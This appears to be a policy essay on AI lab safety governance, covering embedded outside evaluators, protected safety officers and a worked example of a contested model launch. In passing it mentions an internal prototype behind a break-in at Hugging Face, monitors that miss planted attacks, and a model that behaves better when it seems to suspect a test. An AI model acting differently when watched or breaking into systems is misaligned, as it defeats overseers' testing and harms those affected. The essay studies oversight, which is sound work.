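The simplest change to pay is to move the target date for launch bonuses. If the lab accepts a two-week safety delay, it could move the date by two weeks for everyone, so that neither the researcher nor her colleagues lose money. In the earlier example, this would remove the $20,000 cost of asking for a delay and much of her colleagues' reason to be angry with her, although shareholders would still bear the cost of the delay.

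### Outside evaluators inside the labs

The biggest recent promise came in September 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

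Embedded evaluators could also reduce career penalties. A lab can't deny an outside evaluator a promotion, so the evaluator can report a finding that an employee would rather not sign. But the lab may still be able to end the evaluator's access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control and protection from company interference. It also says they shouldn't accept pay that depends on their findings or do other significant business with the lab. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

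Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access by mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The evaluators evidently can publish uncomfortable findings, since METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research caused some alarm in the field.

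OpenAI has been more restrictive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.

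Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can complain directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

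Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. But the committee, which can halt a release, will get the full report, so those who most need to know about such a fault should hear of it.

The rules on talking to staff matter more for career penalties. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. A nervous researcher would therefore have to reveal herself to her employer first. Assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist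 for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is close to the outcome Korbak and colleagues warned of, in which OpenAI gives auditors much more limited access.

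None of these evaluators is known to have stop authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also asks how to ensure the results are useful.

Other promises are less developed. OpenAI was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Such reports could show which failures followed ignored warnings, but only if they include the warnings.

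### What could go wrong

A protected officer may slowly come to see the lab's problems as its executives do, because she works with them every day. She also has a reason to please them if she hopes for another term or a better job at the company. A single fixed term of perhaps four years would help, as would barring her from taking a product job for a year or two afterwards. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors already include cooling-off periods, and a lab could do the same for its own officer.

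Executives may also use her approval to deflect blame if a model causes harm. Her certificate should therefore list what she checked and what she didn't, and the chief executive should sign the decision to release. Qualified Persons accept personal responsibility for their batches, but they certify against much clearer standards than anyone has for frontier models.

Isolation may be the most likely way for a protected safety role to fail. However well her contract protects her, a safety officer can't stop a launch she hasn't heard about. The GDPR requires employers to involve data protection officers in all data protection issues, but the European Data Protection Board found that on average only 28% of organisations, and 21% of officers, said officers were involved all of the time. A lab can make isolation harder by building the safety officer's approval into the release software, so that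 engineers can't put a model into service without it. She would still need colleagues to tell her things, and people tend to avoid someone who can set back their work.

Giving a safety officer the power to stop releases also creates a risk that she will use it too often. If nobody can fire her and the public will blame her only for accidents, she has a strong incentive to say no. A lab could limit each stop to ten business days unless the board's committee extends it. A mistaken stop would still hurt the lab, but the lab could recover, and she would have to explain to someone outside the launch team why she needs longer.

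The strongest objection is that these protections cover only one person. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were staff members, as are most people who notice faults. If the officer is protected but the evaluators who report to her aren't, she will have very little to act on. A remedy could be modelled on the German rule that protects data protection officers for a year after they leave the post. The lab would need the board committee's consent to dismiss or transfer any employee, or cut their computing power, for a year after that employee sends the officer a serious concern.

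Some people would try to use such a rule to save their jobs, so the committee would have to let managers remove someone who really was failing or had broken an important rule. The committee would see only the actions that managers have to report, so it would miss informal penalties, such as no longer inviting someone to lunch.

### A contested launch

Suppose a lab combines these ideas in one design. Its safety officer has a single four-year term, a flat salary and no company shares, and only the board's independent committee can remove her. She manages the evaluators and can stop any release for ten business days. The chief executive can overrule her only in writing, and the committee then has two business days before the launch to reverse the decision. Each model gets at least 20 business days of testing, and releases freeze automatically if the monitors miss more than 20 of 1,000 planted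 attacks.

On day 12 of testing a new model, the monitors miss 34 attacks and the freeze begins. The head of product is annoyed, but he agreed to the limit in January and has no individual to argue with. Engineers spend five days improving the monitors, which then miss 11 of 1,000 new attacks, so the freeze ends with three days of testing left.

A junior evaluator then notices that the model behaves better when it seems to suspect a test. None of the release rules covers this. She tells the officer in a note that there is a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, and that two more weeks of work would have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. The head of product thinks the chance of a fault is 1%.

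A two-week delay would cost about $4 million. The officer assumes that the fault, if it exists, will cause a $200 million accident unless someone finds it first. The investigation is worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above $4 million ÷ (60% × $200 million), or about 3.3%. She asks an embedded outside evaluator, who has read the same transcripts, for an independent estimate. The evaluator says 5%, so the officer stops the release.

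The chief executive disagrees, and he has a reasonable argument. A rival will launch next week, which he thinks raises the cost of waiting to $10 million. At that cost, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 8.3%. He overrules the officer in writing and includes his calculation. The committee accepts that the rival matters but finds the $10 million figure poorly supported. It partly reverses his decision, allowing the lab to release the model to 200 vetted customers while the evaluators investigate for two weeks. All bonuses tied to the full launch move to the new date.

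The investigation finds nothing. This was the most likely result, because even if the outside evaluator's 5% estimate was exactly right, the investigation had only a 3% chance of finding a fault. If the officer ordered ten such delays, she would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing in any of them. The committee therefore doesn't count the result against the officer. The junior evaluator's reviewer, who has no part in the launch, reads her original note and the outside evaluator's estimate, and concludes that her concern was reasonable but her probability estimate was somewhat high.

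Four months later, the manager of the next model asks to replace her with someone "more pragmatic". Because she raised a serious concern within the past year, he has to justify the request to the committee. He can't point to any fault in her work except the two-week delay, so she stays on the project.
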